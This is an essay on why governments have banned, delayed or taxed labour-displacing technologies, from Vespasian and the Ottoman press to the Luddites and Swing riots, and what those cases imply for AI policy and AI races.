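# When governments slow disruptive technology to protect domestic stability, and what that implies for AI races

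## Why a government might hold back a useful machine

Governments have sometimes banned, delayed or taxed a technology that would have made their countries richer, because they feared it would cause unrest at home. Other governments allowed similar technologies, then compensated the people who lost out or used soldiers against them. Economic historians have long argued about this choice, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because it can now do much of the work people are paid to do.

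An early case comes from the reign of the Roman emperor Vespasian (AD 69 to 79). Suetonius, in *The Life of Vespasian*, written around AD 120, says that an engineer offered to move some heavy columns to the Capitol at little cost. Vespasian rewarded him well for his invention but declined to use it, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons." The usual reading is that hauling columns by hand gave many poor Romans wages, and Vespasian preferred paying them to saving the money.

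A ruler might be offered a machine that would double the country's output of cloth but take away the living of a hundred thousand weavers. Economists use the term displacement for the loss of jobs or livelihoods because a technology does the work instead. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in *Technological Inertia in Economic History* that resistance to new techniques usually works outside the market. People who cannot beat a machine on price can still petition, sue, lobby or riot, and the ruler has to deal with all of these. Mokyr later rejected, as a description of the past, the view that the market alone decides, with firms buying a machine if it pays and ignoring it if it doesn't (Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*).

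### Three fears

Blocking is any government act intended to stop or delay a technology. Governments can block technologies out of different worries, and the worry determines which other responses might have worked.

The most obvious reason is fear of unrest. Displaced workers may strike, burn mills or march on the capital, and where there are elections they may vote the government out. Vespasian's remark about feeding the commons is a loose example. A ruler with this fear doesn't object to the machine itself. If someone had found another way to feed the commons, Vespasian could have accepted the machine and the cheaper columns.

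A ruler may also fear that a technology will weaken his control, even if nobody loses a job. A printing press spreads opinions he would rather suppress, a cheap gun lets a peasant face a trained warrior, and a new industry can create rich men who don't depend on the court. New technology may make a ruler easier to remove even as it enriches his country. Acemoglu and Robinson named this the "political replacement effect" in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). Relief for weavers doesn't address this problem, because the ruler fears for his own power.

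A ruler may also want to protect the income of allies. Guild masters, landowners and holders of state monopolies own things that a new technique can make worthless, and the ruler depends on their taxes or loyalty. Mokyr gives these vested interests much of the blame. A ruler could in principle pay them off, but an ally may well prefer a protected business today to a promise of payments later. Mokyr also points to intellectuals who oppose new technology on principle. They matter here mainly because a ruler with another motive can use their arguments.

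Real cases mix these fears with one another and with motives unrelated to stability. In 2026 Chinese regulators reportedly stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles after a mass failure of robotaxis in Wuhan. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who recounts the episode in *China's biggest weakness on AI* (The Korea Times, 2026), notes that the city's cab drivers had long petitioned the authorities to slow the rollout. The suspension alone doesn't show whether regulators wanted to improve safety or placate angry drivers, and they could easily have wanted both.

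### Four responses

A ruler offered the machine can block or delay it, or can permit it and then leave the people it harms to cope on their own, compensate them, or repress them. Vespasian chose a mild form of blocking. In Germany, the Hamburg Labour Court permitted the technology when it rejected a works council's demand that an employer bar its staff from using ChatGPT. Denmark compensates workers through its "flexicurity" system, which gives them weak protection against dismissal but generous unemployment benefits, retraining and help finding new work. Britain chose repression in 1812, when it sent the army against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines, and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Frey uses the German, Danish and British examples to argue that compensation gets machines adopted more reliably than force does.

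States combine these responses and also move between them. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, describes one such shift. It says that craft guilds kept new techniques out for much of the medieval period. About half a century before the Luddite riots, governments in Britain and elsewhere in Europe began to rule against guilds that went to court to challenge new machines. Britain completed the change when it sent troops against the Luddites.

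Beyond permitting a machine, a government can pay for it to arrive sooner, and this is what politicians now mostly talk about. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and sorted the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work. Enablement and investment made up 55.2% of the mentions, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation only 2.3%. Parties in government leaned further towards enablement than parties in opposition. These figures measure only talk, and there was little of it, since speeches on AI and work stayed below one percent of the total even in 2026. The 21.8% also overstates support for blocking AI, because the category includes milder measures such as safeguards and a voice for workers alongside moratoria and robot taxes. The near-absence of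 compensation is striking, since many researchers who study automation expect politics to centre on it.

### The tools of delay

The crudest tool is an outright ban, which Canada imposed in 2022 on 5G network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. A tax keeps the technology legal but makes it expensive, as did the 100% tariff that Canada charged on Chinese electric cars until recently. A quota lets in a fixed amount, and under a trade agreement in 2026 Canada replaced that tariff with a 6.1% duty and a limit of 49,000 cars a year. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* presents all three as present-day obstacles to new technology. They illustrate the tools well but are poor examples of fear for domestic order, because the stated ground for the 5G ban was national security and the car measures were trade policy.

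If a technology requires a licence, the government can slow it just by issuing no new ones, as Chinese regulators reportedly did with autonomous vehicles. Limits on dismissal work less directly. In late April 2026, a Chinese court ruled that an AI firm could not legally dismiss an employee merely because it had automated his role. Under such a rule, a firm can keep its software but loses the wage savings that were probably its reason for buying it. Frey illustrates what job protection can cost in Europe with the software company SAP, which set aside 2.2 billion euros for voluntary buyouts and early retirement when it cut roughly 8,000 positions in 2024.

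Slow permits are the hardest of these tools to see, because nobody refuses anything. A rule that every new system must pass an evaluation before release, or be released in stages, delays it for as long as those steps take. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models how rapid AI adoption could affect an economy, recommends such rules partly because the delay would keep AI's growth and spread below the speed at which displacement in the model becomes explosive. A government could use the same rule to protect safety, jobs or a favoured incumbent, and the text of the rule might be much the same in each case.

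### Development, deployment and diffusion

A government that wants to "slow AI" has to choose which part of it to slow. Development means building more capable versions of a technology, such as new frontier AI models. Deployment means putting it to use in firms, services and public bodies, and diffusion is the spread of that use across an economy over time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates similar stages in *AI as Normal Technology*. A language model is a new capability, while a code editor built on it is a product. People then start making simple apps with the editor, and their habits adapt later to what it allows. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products.

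A country can lead in developing a technology but lag far behind in using it. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that the United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks 21st in AI use. In the second quarter of 2026, 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告* (2026). The UAE and Singapore have the highest rates of use, but neither builds the strongest models.

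A state can slow one stage of AI while speeding up another, because development happens in a few laboratories with very large computers and deployment happens in millions of workplaces, so different rules reach them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, suggests that a halt to further development should ideally leave existing systems running, since this would make the halt cheaper and easier to defend politically. A state can also do the reverse, using rules for a single sector to slow AI in legal services or health administration without restricting it elsewhere or stopping the laboratories' work. China's guidelines of October 2026 roughly follow this approach, prioritising AI where labour is short or work is dangerous and managing its pace in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's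 Impact on Jobs* (2026).

Deployment and development aren't fully separate. Revenue from current products helps pay for new models, so severe enough limits on deployment would eventually slow development too. A moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed in the United States, would affect both at once, because data centres are used to train new models and to run existing ones.

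Military use needs its own category, because a government may keep AI out of call centres while putting it into missile defence. It may also restrict military uses but not civilian ones. Several nations, for example, have given assurances about human control over nuclear launch decisions without promising anything about office work.

### Races and resilience

Fear of a rival counteracts all three domestic fears. If a state falls behind in technology, another state may be able to defeat or dominate it, and this external threat is why talk of an "AI race" is persuasive. Broadly, an AI race is a competition between states, or between firms they back, to lead in developing or deploying AI. People often use the phrase to mean only one half of that definition.

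In Washington, an "AI race" tends to mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that such a race would bring three dangers: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. They also observe that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had gone further in *Against racing to AGI*, doubting that any race to AGI was under way.

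Chinese firms compete hard in other areas. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan lists efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products such as cars and robots. He attributes this partly to Beijing's policy and partly to American export controls, which leave Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likewise argues that the race that matters is over how widely industries adopt AI, and that it can have several winners.

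How much a state loses by blocking AI depends on which of these races it is in. In a race to AGI, a government loses little directly by keeping AI out of its call centres, as long as its laboratories stay funded, but in a race for diffusion, every delayed rollout sets it back. Nobody is sure who leads in diffusion. One survey from July 2024 found that 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that other surveys contradict it.

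How much delay a government feels it needs depends on its domestic resilience, meaning how much displacement the country can absorb before unrest or political defeat. Unemployment pay and new jobs increase resilience. So does trust in the government, because people will put up with a bad year if they believe the promise of a better one. Coercion can also add to it. South Korea and Taiwan suppressed independent unions while they industrialised, and Frey argues in The Korea Times that they could do so because factory jobs and living standards were rising at the same time. He thinks China now lacks both cushions against unrest, because its growth is slowing and its public social spending is only about 10% of GDP, less than half the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

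Resilience is hard to measure before something tests it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has proposed that the EU run stress tests in which officials model a sudden wave of AI job losses and assess how well social protection, education and tax policy would work.

### How to judge a historical case

The past supplies plenty of stories about rulers and machines, and their value as evidence varies a great deal. Four questions help to sort them:

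1. Did the blocking happen, on evidence close to the time?
2. Was domestic stability the motive, as opposed to security, religion, trade or plain cost?
3. Did a rival state gain from the delay?
4. How did it end? The ruler may have relented, fallen, or kept the machine out for good.

Vespasian's refusal of a machine for moving columns is a rather weak example of a government holding back technology to protect stability. The only source is Suetonius, who wrote some forty years after the emperor's death. He tells the story in a chapter about imperial generosity, after salaries for teachers of rhetoric and gifts to poets and artists, so he had a reason to portray the emperor as kind. The remark he quotes gives a motive, but it could express either fear of a hungry crowd or ordinary charity. No rival state stood to gain from cheaper column-moving, and Suetonius doesn't say what became of the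 invention. Vespasian declined to use it himself but did not forbid anyone else to use it.

The third question is the most open to abuse, because it is easy to blame a lost war on a state's decision to block a technology fifty years earlier, even when the two are unrelated. To show that a rival gained from that decision, a historian needs some account of what the missing technology would have changed.

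Selection makes all of this worse, because later writers pass on the dramatic cases. They are more likely to repeat a story about a death sentence for printers than one about a permit delayed for nine years, and they write hardly anything about rulers who considered blocking a machine but didn't. A collection of famous cases will therefore tend to exaggerate how often rulers impose outright bans and how badly things turn out afterwards.

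The Ottoman sultan Selim I is a standard example. Calestous Juma, who wrote a book on resistance to new technologies, relates in The New Dawn's *Innovation and Its Discontents* that in 1515 the sultan "is said to have decreed" death for anyone who occupied himself with printing. With "is said," Juma warns that the story is second-hand, a warning that later retellings may well omit.

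## Printing, firearms and looms before 1780

Writers on technology keep retelling the same few early refusals: Selim I supposedly decreed death for printers, Vespasian turned down a device for moving columns, Elizabeth I refused to back a knitting machine, German and Dutch authorities banned the ribbon loom, and Japan supposedly gave up the gun. Vespasian didn't ban the device, and Elizabeth probably didn't ban the knitting machine.

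### Elizabeth I and the stocking frame

William Lee, by tradition a curate from Calverton near Nottingham, invented a machine for knitting stockings in 1589 and asked the queen for a patent. She is said to have refused because the machine would make beggars of her poor subjects who knitted by hand. The World Bank's World Development Report 2019 quotes her words.

Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) describes an attempt to trace those words to their source. The World Bank's footnote led to a county history whose online version doesn't seem to contain them. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson cite a village website on which Lee narrates his life in the first person. The search ended at a history of the framework knitters that Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader, published in 1831, some 240 years after the supposed conversation.

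Henson did name his informants. One began his apprenticeship in London in 1711, another in Nottingham under Queen Anne, and the third was a Mr Woods of Godalming. Their accounts agreed, but at least two of them entered the trade more than a century after Lee's audience, and all three may have been repeating a legend of the trade. The story also suited Henson's politics. He wanted the government to regulate industry to protect workers' living standards, and a queen who put knitters before a machine gave him a precedent. He reported only the "purport" of her answer, not her exact words.

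Even taken at face value, the speech describes a refusal of money and a patent, not a ban. A patent was then a monopoly, so without one Lee and everyone else remained free to use the machine. Henson also gives other reasons for the refusal. Preparations against the Spanish Armada had drained the treasury, and Parliament was angry about royal monopolies on salt, oil, iron and about a hundred other goods. In his version, the queen adds that she might have granted a patent for silk stockings, since that would have affected few people. Lee then spent seven or eight years building a machine that could knit silk, but he still got no patent. Sympathy for poor knitters wouldn't explain this second refusal, whereas an empty treasury and the quarrel over monopolies could explain both.

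France might have gained from Lee's frame, because the Duke of Sully, chief minister to Henry IV, lured Lee and his workmen to Rouen. But an assassin killed the king in 1610, and Lee died the same year. His frames then spread in England anyway, and were soon in heavy use in London and Nottinghamshire, according to the Science Museum Group's *William Lee*. Nottinghamshire HER's *Inventions from Nottingham* warns that little about Lee is certain, but the frame and its later success are not in doubt. The queen's speech is better evidence of what knitters believed around 1800 than of what Elizabeth thought in 1589.

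### Guilds and the ribbon loom

A ribbon loom let one person weave several ribbons at once, which threatened workers who had guilds to defend them. The record here is much firmer, except for its most famous episode. In 1636 the Italian abbot Secondo Lancellotti printed a story he got from one Anton Müller, who claimed to have seen such a loom in Danzig. In the story, the town's rulers feared that the loom would put many workers out of work, so they had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Karl Marx repeated this in *Capital* (1867), but it is hearsay about a secret killing and isn't usable as evidence.

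The bans are better documented, because governments issued them in writing and dated them. Marx lists many of them. In Leiden, rioting ribbon weavers forced the town council to prohibit the loom soon after it arrived in 1629. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, restricted it by several decrees, then permitted it under conditions in 1661. Cologne prohibited it in 1676. An imperial edict banned it throughout Germany in 1685, and Emperor Charles VI renewed the edict in 1719. Hamburg's senate had a loom burned in public. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

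A guild was an association of a town's master craftsmen, usually with the sole right to practise their trade there. Masters who wanted to stop a machine petitioned the town council. In many towns guildsmen sat on that council, and all the councillors lived in the same town as any weavers who lost their work. If the council agreed, it passed an ordinance against the machine, and the guild's inspectors could search for forbidden looms.

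A town's ban worked only inside the town, so a merchant could set up the same loom in a village or a rival town and send cheaper ribbon back. In the late 1660s Emanuel Hoffmann brought a ribbon loom from the Netherlands to Basel, where the council tolerated it. Bans in other towns gave Basel more customers, and the city grew into one of Europe's main producers of silk ribbon.

A guild in that position needed a ban that also covered its competitors, which is presumably why the matter went to the emperor. But he relied on princes and towns to enforce his edict, and whichever of them didn't enforce it would win the trade. Some of them probably disobeyed, since Charles VI needed to renew the ban after 34 years.

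The scribes' guild of Paris kept the printing press out of the city for about 20 years, but by 1480 more than 110 presses were at work in Western European towns. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) notes that printing was harder to suppress in Europe because a printer harassed by one ruler could move to another ruler's territory.

For the ribbon loom, the answer to all four questions is yes. Authorities blocked it because they feared it would displace workers, other towns profited, and the bans eventually gave way. The rivals' gains were commercial, though, and no town lost a war because it lacked the loom.

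### Why the Ottomans took up guns but not the press

A printer in the Ottoman Empire could escape the sultan's rules only by leaving. The first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, then written in Arabic script, came nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's invention. By contrast, the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, took up guns within a few decades of the 1380s, and most of them carried firearms by the mid-sixteenth century. In a 1560 letter reproduced in *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), the Habsburg envoy Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq wrote that no nation borrowed useful foreign inventions more readily than the Turks, yet nobody could persuade them to print.

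Coşgel and colleagues explain both reactions with a model of a ruler who cares only about his revenue. General hostility to novelty can't explain both.

The ruler's subjects produce a surplus, S₀, which he taxes at a rate t. He loses a fraction δ of the tax to evasion, corruption and the cost of collection, so his effective tax rate is β₀ = (1 − δ)t and he receives β₀S₀. δ is lower when people accept his right to rule, or fear the consequences of denying it, because they pay more readily. The economists call this acceptance legitimacy, and the ruler gets it from agents: clerics who preach loyalty, notables with a local following, and soldiers.

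Now a new technology arrives. Let θ stand for how far the ruler allows it, from 1 (not at all) up to θ* (its most productive use). The surplus grows in proportion to θ. The technology also multiplies the effective tax rate by e^(γθ), where γ is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it undermines it. His revenue becomes:

β₀S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

This rises with θ only while 1 + γθ is above zero, which gives three possible policies:

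- If γ is above −1/θ*, he allows the technology freely.
- If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ*, he allows it up to θ = −1/γ and forbids the rest.
- If γ is below −1, he suppresses it completely.

Suppose that full use of the technology would triple the surplus, so that θ* = 3. With γ at −0.2, free use would roughly double the ruler's revenue, so he permits it. With γ at −0.5, free use would raise his revenue by about 10% compared with a ban, but limiting the technology to θ = 2 would raise it by about 21%, so he restricts it. With γ at −1.2, free use would cut his revenue by nearly three quarters, so he bans it.

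Coşgel and colleagues put the press low on this scale because of how Ottoman clerics secured people's loyalty to the sultan. Scholars passed on knowledge by word of mouth, and a student had to read a text aloud to his teacher's satisfaction before he could teach it himself. Preachers gave the Friday sermon in the sultan's name. Jurists could justify higher taxes. In the sixteenth century Ebu's-su'ud, the empire's chief jurisconsult, ruled that a tithe need not be a tenth and could be as high as half. Cheap books would have let people learn without these men, making them less useful to the sultan.

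Guns had the opposite effect. The government used them to conquer territory it could tax, and the soldiers who carried them also collected taxes. Even so, the government tried to limit the spread of firearms in the countryside, where people might have used them against it.

A ruler must also enforce whatever he bans, and it is easier to watch for a typeface than to read every title. This may be why Jews could print in Istanbul from 1493, and Armenians from the 1560s, as long as they used their own scripts. Rulers in Western Europe faced a different trade-off because kings had relied less on the Church since the late thirteenth century, and universities already produced books outside Church control.

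By the 1720s the Ottoman balance had shifted as well. A few families had captured the top religious posts, and the clergy's reputation had suffered. Provincial notables, who collected taxes and kept order, had taken over much of the preachers' role in keeping subjects loyal. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III licensed İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, to print in Turkish on subjects other than religion.

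This elegant account explains why the same government could welcome guns and restrict books. But nobody has measured γ. Coşgel and colleagues infer that printing threatened the sultan's legitimacy from what they know of the clergy, and partly from the restriction itself. A model with a free parameter for each technology and each century will fit most histories. The account also assumes that the sultan did restrict printing.

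### The missing decree

As a graduate student, Kathryn Schwartz knew of no Ottoman decree that matched the standard claim that Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Blair (2023), who taught her, describes the search that led to Schwartz's article "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?" (2017).

Schwartz found no text of either ban, but she did find two later decrees on printed books, neither of which forbids them. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and in 1727 Ahmed III gave Müteferrika his licence. She traced the citations for the bans to André Thevet, a French cosmographer, who wrote in 1584 that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks to use printed books on pain of death. Thevet offered no evidence, and another writer once sued him for publishing that writer's work without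 credit. Thevet also described a penalty for using printed books, whereas in later versions the penalty is for printing them.

Schwartz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), argues that early modern European scholars created the claim that sultans banned printing while looking for reasons why Ottomans did not print. These scholars took the absence of printing as a sign of Ottoman inadequacy. Blair adds that nineteenth-century Ottoman historians also found the story convenient because it supported their case for limiting the influence of religion.

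No text of the 1485 or 1515 order has been found, but a Turkish historian pointed out in 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so a genuine order would be missing too. There is better evidence for a narrower restriction on Arabic type. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, finds no archival trace of the two bans but collects several reports of such limits. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who was in Istanbul in the late 1540s, wrote that the city's Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. A Jewish book collector who hoped to print there in 1634 planned to set his Arabic text in Hebrew letters, "because the Turks do not want it" in Arabic ones. The licence of 1727 promised that printing would "be unveiled like a bride", which also suggests that something was changing. Some rule or settled custom against printing in Arabic script very probably existed, though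 it probably did not carry the death penalty.

Witnesses disagree about the motive. Count Marsigli, who knew the language and had lived among the Janissaries as a prisoner, denied that there was any prohibition. He wrote that the Turks did without printing to protect the livelihoods of about 90,000 copyists in Istanbul, which would make this a case of displacement. Giovanni Battista Donado, a Venetian envoy there in the 1680s, rejected that explanation and blamed distrust of Christians. Paul Rycaut, an Englishman writing in 1668, thought that the government feared learning as well as the loss of scribes' work. He is the only witness who comes close to the legitimacy argument, but he was describing a government he disliked and considered a tyranny. Busbecq reported a belief that scripture would cease to be scripture if printed. Müteferrika, the only printer among them, wrote in 1726 that statesmen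 had often considered a press but had lacked people who knew the craft.

Demand may also have been weak. The Medici press in Rome published Avicenna's medical *Canon* in Arabic in 1593, and an Istanbul bookseller struggled to sell a copy even though it was much cheaper than the manuscripts. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 unsold copies, along with 1,967 of a commentary on Euclid. After the licence of 1727, Turkish presses produced only 33 titles in the rest of the century, and Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real start of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues reply that the licence still excluded religious books, which had the surest market, and went only to selected people. The government lifted the ban on Islamic subjects in 1802, and in the decade after 1831 six new presses issued 278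 books. Weak demand and official restriction could easily have reinforced each other, since few people learn to read where there are few books to buy.

*Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes poll-tax receipts printed from woodblocks in the 1690s. The receipts may be forgeries, but if the treasury ordered them, the state was willing to print in Arabic script when this helped it collect taxes, much as the revenue model would predict.

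It is hard to name an Ottoman defeat that printed books would have prevented. The sultans did adopt guns, which suggests that they paid attention to technologies their enemies could use directly against them.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual counterexample, because it supposedly renounced firearms and came to no harm for two centuries. The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In Perrin's account, the Japanese took up European firearms in 1543 and soon improved them, for instance with a waterproof cover that let a matchlock fire in the rain. By 1575 the gun had beaten the sword. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637, until Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in the 1850s. Perrin stressed that the samurai, the hereditary warriors, resented a weapon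 that let a peasant kill a swordsman. He drew large lessons about technology and growth from the story. Watt (1979), in *A giant step back*, enjoyed the story but couldn't see how it proved those lessons.

Historians of Japan have since challenged the story itself. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarizes their findings, beginning with the "sword hunt" of 1588. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord unifying the country, ordered peasants to surrender their weapons, including guns. But the next article of his order mentioned only swords, and in practice officials mostly wanted to stop peasants from carrying swords because they marked out the warrior class. Other orders let villagers keep guns for killing boar and deer.

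Japanese villagers kept many firearms. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they owned 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, years in which Perrin describes Japan as giving up guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants held more than 1,000 guns and the warriors 200. The case hardest to reconcile with Perrin's account followed the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, a rare revolt in which both sides shot to kill. The lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639.

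The Japanese did largely stop shooting at each other. In 1610 the shogunate, the Tokugawa family's military government, threatened to wipe out any village that took up arms in a quarrel over land or water. Domains registered guns, and villages decided who could be trusted with one. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. Lords mostly avoided firing on protesting peasants for fear of losing their consent, and peasants who brought guns to a protest used them to make signals. The rulers' motive does seem to have been domestic order, and the evidence for it is better than in the tales of Vespasian or Elizabeth. Their controls were closer to a licensing system than a ban, and had nothing to do with protecting jobs.

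Japan's rulers could neglect military technology because nobody was threatening them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military competition punishes states that neglect useful weapons, and Japan faced very little of it from abroad between the 1630s and the 1850s. At home, the shogunate had subdued its rivals, and any arms race with them had certainly ended. The shogunate still had some need for guns, since the lord of Mibu had to keep 80 ready for it in case of war. The lupusyonderboy blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* therefore quotes a view that goes too far, that the shogunate had no need to make firearms once the regional lords could no longer get them. Perry's arrival showed how much Japan's security had depended on distance. But his steamships were the product of an industrial economy, which Japan lacked and would not have gained by having more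 muskets in its villages.

### How much weight the early cases can bear

Only the ribbon loom is a well-documented case of governments forbidding a machine to protect people's work. Vespasian and Elizabeth only refused to sponsor inventions, and nobody has seen the decree attributed to Selim. We therefore can't tell from the early record how often rulers blocked technology out of fear of unrest.

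Differences in territorial control and outside competition offer a plausible reason why some restrictions lasted longer than others. A town council could keep out a loom only until neighbouring towns undersold it, while the Ottoman and Japanese governments controlled large territories and kept their restrictions for generations. Large territory wasn't enough by itself, since the emperor had formal authority across Germany and the looms still spread there. A ruler also needed real control over the places where the work might move, and no rivals who could take advantage of the delay. Two or three cases can't establish a general rule, particularly since weak demand for books may partly explain the Ottoman case. But the explanation fits the ribbon weavers, who lost their trade despite winning almost every ruling they asked for.

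## Britain sides with the machines, 1769–1834

English law once restricted machines much as German law restricted the ribbon loom. An act of 1551 banned gig mills, which raised the nap on woollen cloth, and another in 1555 limited how many looms country weavers and clothiers could keep. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 required long apprenticeships and let magistrates fix wages. By 1812 Parliament had repealed the laws on woollen machinery and made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death.

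### From restricting machines to protecting them

For most of the eighteenth century, workers who attacked machines had a fair chance of getting what they wanted. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) describes a rough form of bargaining in which workers petitioned and threatened before they struck or smashed anything. Local officials often responded by making the employer return to customary methods.

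In May 1768 about 500 sawyers took apart Charles Dingley's new mechanical sawmill in London. The next year Parliament made it a capital crime for a riotous crowd to demolish a mill. The same act protected mine engines and the fences around enclosed land, so Parliament probably meant to protect property in general rather than labour-saving machines in particular.

Parliament's new law did not deter the cotton workers of Lancashire. In 1779 crowds around Blackburn destroyed every carding engine, a machine that combs raw cotton for spinning, and every spinning jenny with more than 24 spindles. A jenny lets one person spin many threads at once, and the crowds spared the small ones that a family could work at home. At Chorley they wrecked the water-powered spinning frames of Richard Arkwright, the best-known cotton manufacturer of the day.

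Lancashire's magistrates met that November and agreed that the new machines had caused the riots, but resolved that the machines had greatly benefited the county. They argued that destroying them there would only move them to another county, and that if Parliament banned them throughout Britain, foreigners would adopt them and take British trade. The ribbon weavers' guilds had already faced the same problem among towns, when Basel grew rich on a loom that others had banned.

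Some inventors left after workers turned against their machines. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, moved from Lancashire to Nottinghamshire after crowds destroyed his machines. In 1733 the weavers of Colchester petitioned the king to stop John Kay's flying shuttle, and Kay later moved to France, as Greif and Iyigun (2012) recount in *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations*. Kay had also spent years fighting over his patent, so the weavers' opposition wasn't his only reason to leave.

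### Keeping the machines at home

Parliament also tried to stop foreigners from getting the machines. From 1719 it punished anyone who recruited skilled workers to practise their trade abroad, and a worker who ignored an order to come home could lose his property and his rights as a subject. In 1774 it banned the export of tools used to make cotton and linen, and in 1781 it extended the ban to machines, models and plans. It let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 but kept some restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843.

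These laws are in tension with the magistrates' argument. If Britain could have kept its inventions from leaving, Parliament could have slowed their use at home without giving France the machines, at least until French inventors caught up. The magistrates assumed that machines would get out, and they were right. By 1789 the city of Rouen in Normandy had bought English textile machines, and English makers such as George Garnett had set up workshops there. That year Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America, where he soon built water-powered spinning machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. The bans didn't prevent copying, though they probably made it slower and more expensive.

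### The woollen laws and the Luddites

The old restrictions on woollen machinery were still in force in 1800. Cloth finishers in the West Country attacked gig mills between 1799 and 1802, but they also hired lawyers to enforce the Tudor statutes against their employers. Parliament suspended those statutes in 1803, renewed the suspension each year and repealed them in 1809. By 1814 it had also abolished compulsory apprenticeship and the magistrates' power to fix wages. Workers could no longer use these laws to oppose a machine, and since 1799 the Combination Acts had made it a crime for them to organise against their employers.

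The Luddites began breaking stocking frames in the Midlands in early 1811. The frame descended from William Lee's machine of 1589, so it was not new to the knitters. They wanted better pay and an end to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of wide cloth. Fear of being replaced by machines mattered more in Yorkshire, where cloth finishers attacked shearing frames, and in Lancashire, where crowds attacked factories that used steam looms. Griffin argues in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that machine-breakers of this period generally objected to what machinery did to workers and their communities, not to innovation itself.

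Luddites in the Midlands broke about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames. Across all three regions, the first wave of attacks did perhaps £100,000 of damage. The government sent 12,000 troops, which Horn compares with the fewer than 10,000 Wellington took to the Iberian peninsula in 1808. The comparison overstates the priority ministers gave to Luddism, because Wellington's army later grew far larger, but 12,000 was still a remarkably large force to use against machine-breakers.

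In February 1812 ministers introduced a bill to make frame-breaking a capital crime, and it became law in March. Courts hanged more than 30 Luddites in 1812 and 1813. According to Horn, the Luddites and the later Swing rioters together killed only two people.

Even so, machine-breakers sometimes delayed the adoption of a machine, because manufacturers still risked losing their buildings even when Parliament made attacks a crime. After the attacks of 1799–1802, the gig mill did not return to the West Country until after 1815. Rioters in Leicester discouraged mechanised worsted spinning there for about a generation. In 1792 arsonists burned a Manchester factory that held 24 power looms, and the economist Alessandro Nuvolari considers this the main reason weavers took so long to adopt them.

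### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The largest wave of unrest in modern English history began in the countryside in August 1830. Farm labourers burned barns, attacked local officials and sent threatening letters signed by a fictional "Captain Swing". In the second half of that year alone, they attacked 514 threshing machines. Threshing separates grain from the stalk and husk. Labourers had done it by hand with a flail, and it could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

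Historians disagree about whether machines caused the Swing riots of 1830. Bad weather, a poor harvest, Irish immigration, discontent over poor relief and news of revolution in France and Belgium all came at about the same time. Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that accounts of both the Luddites and the Swing rioters had greatly exaggerated workers' fear of being replaced by machines.

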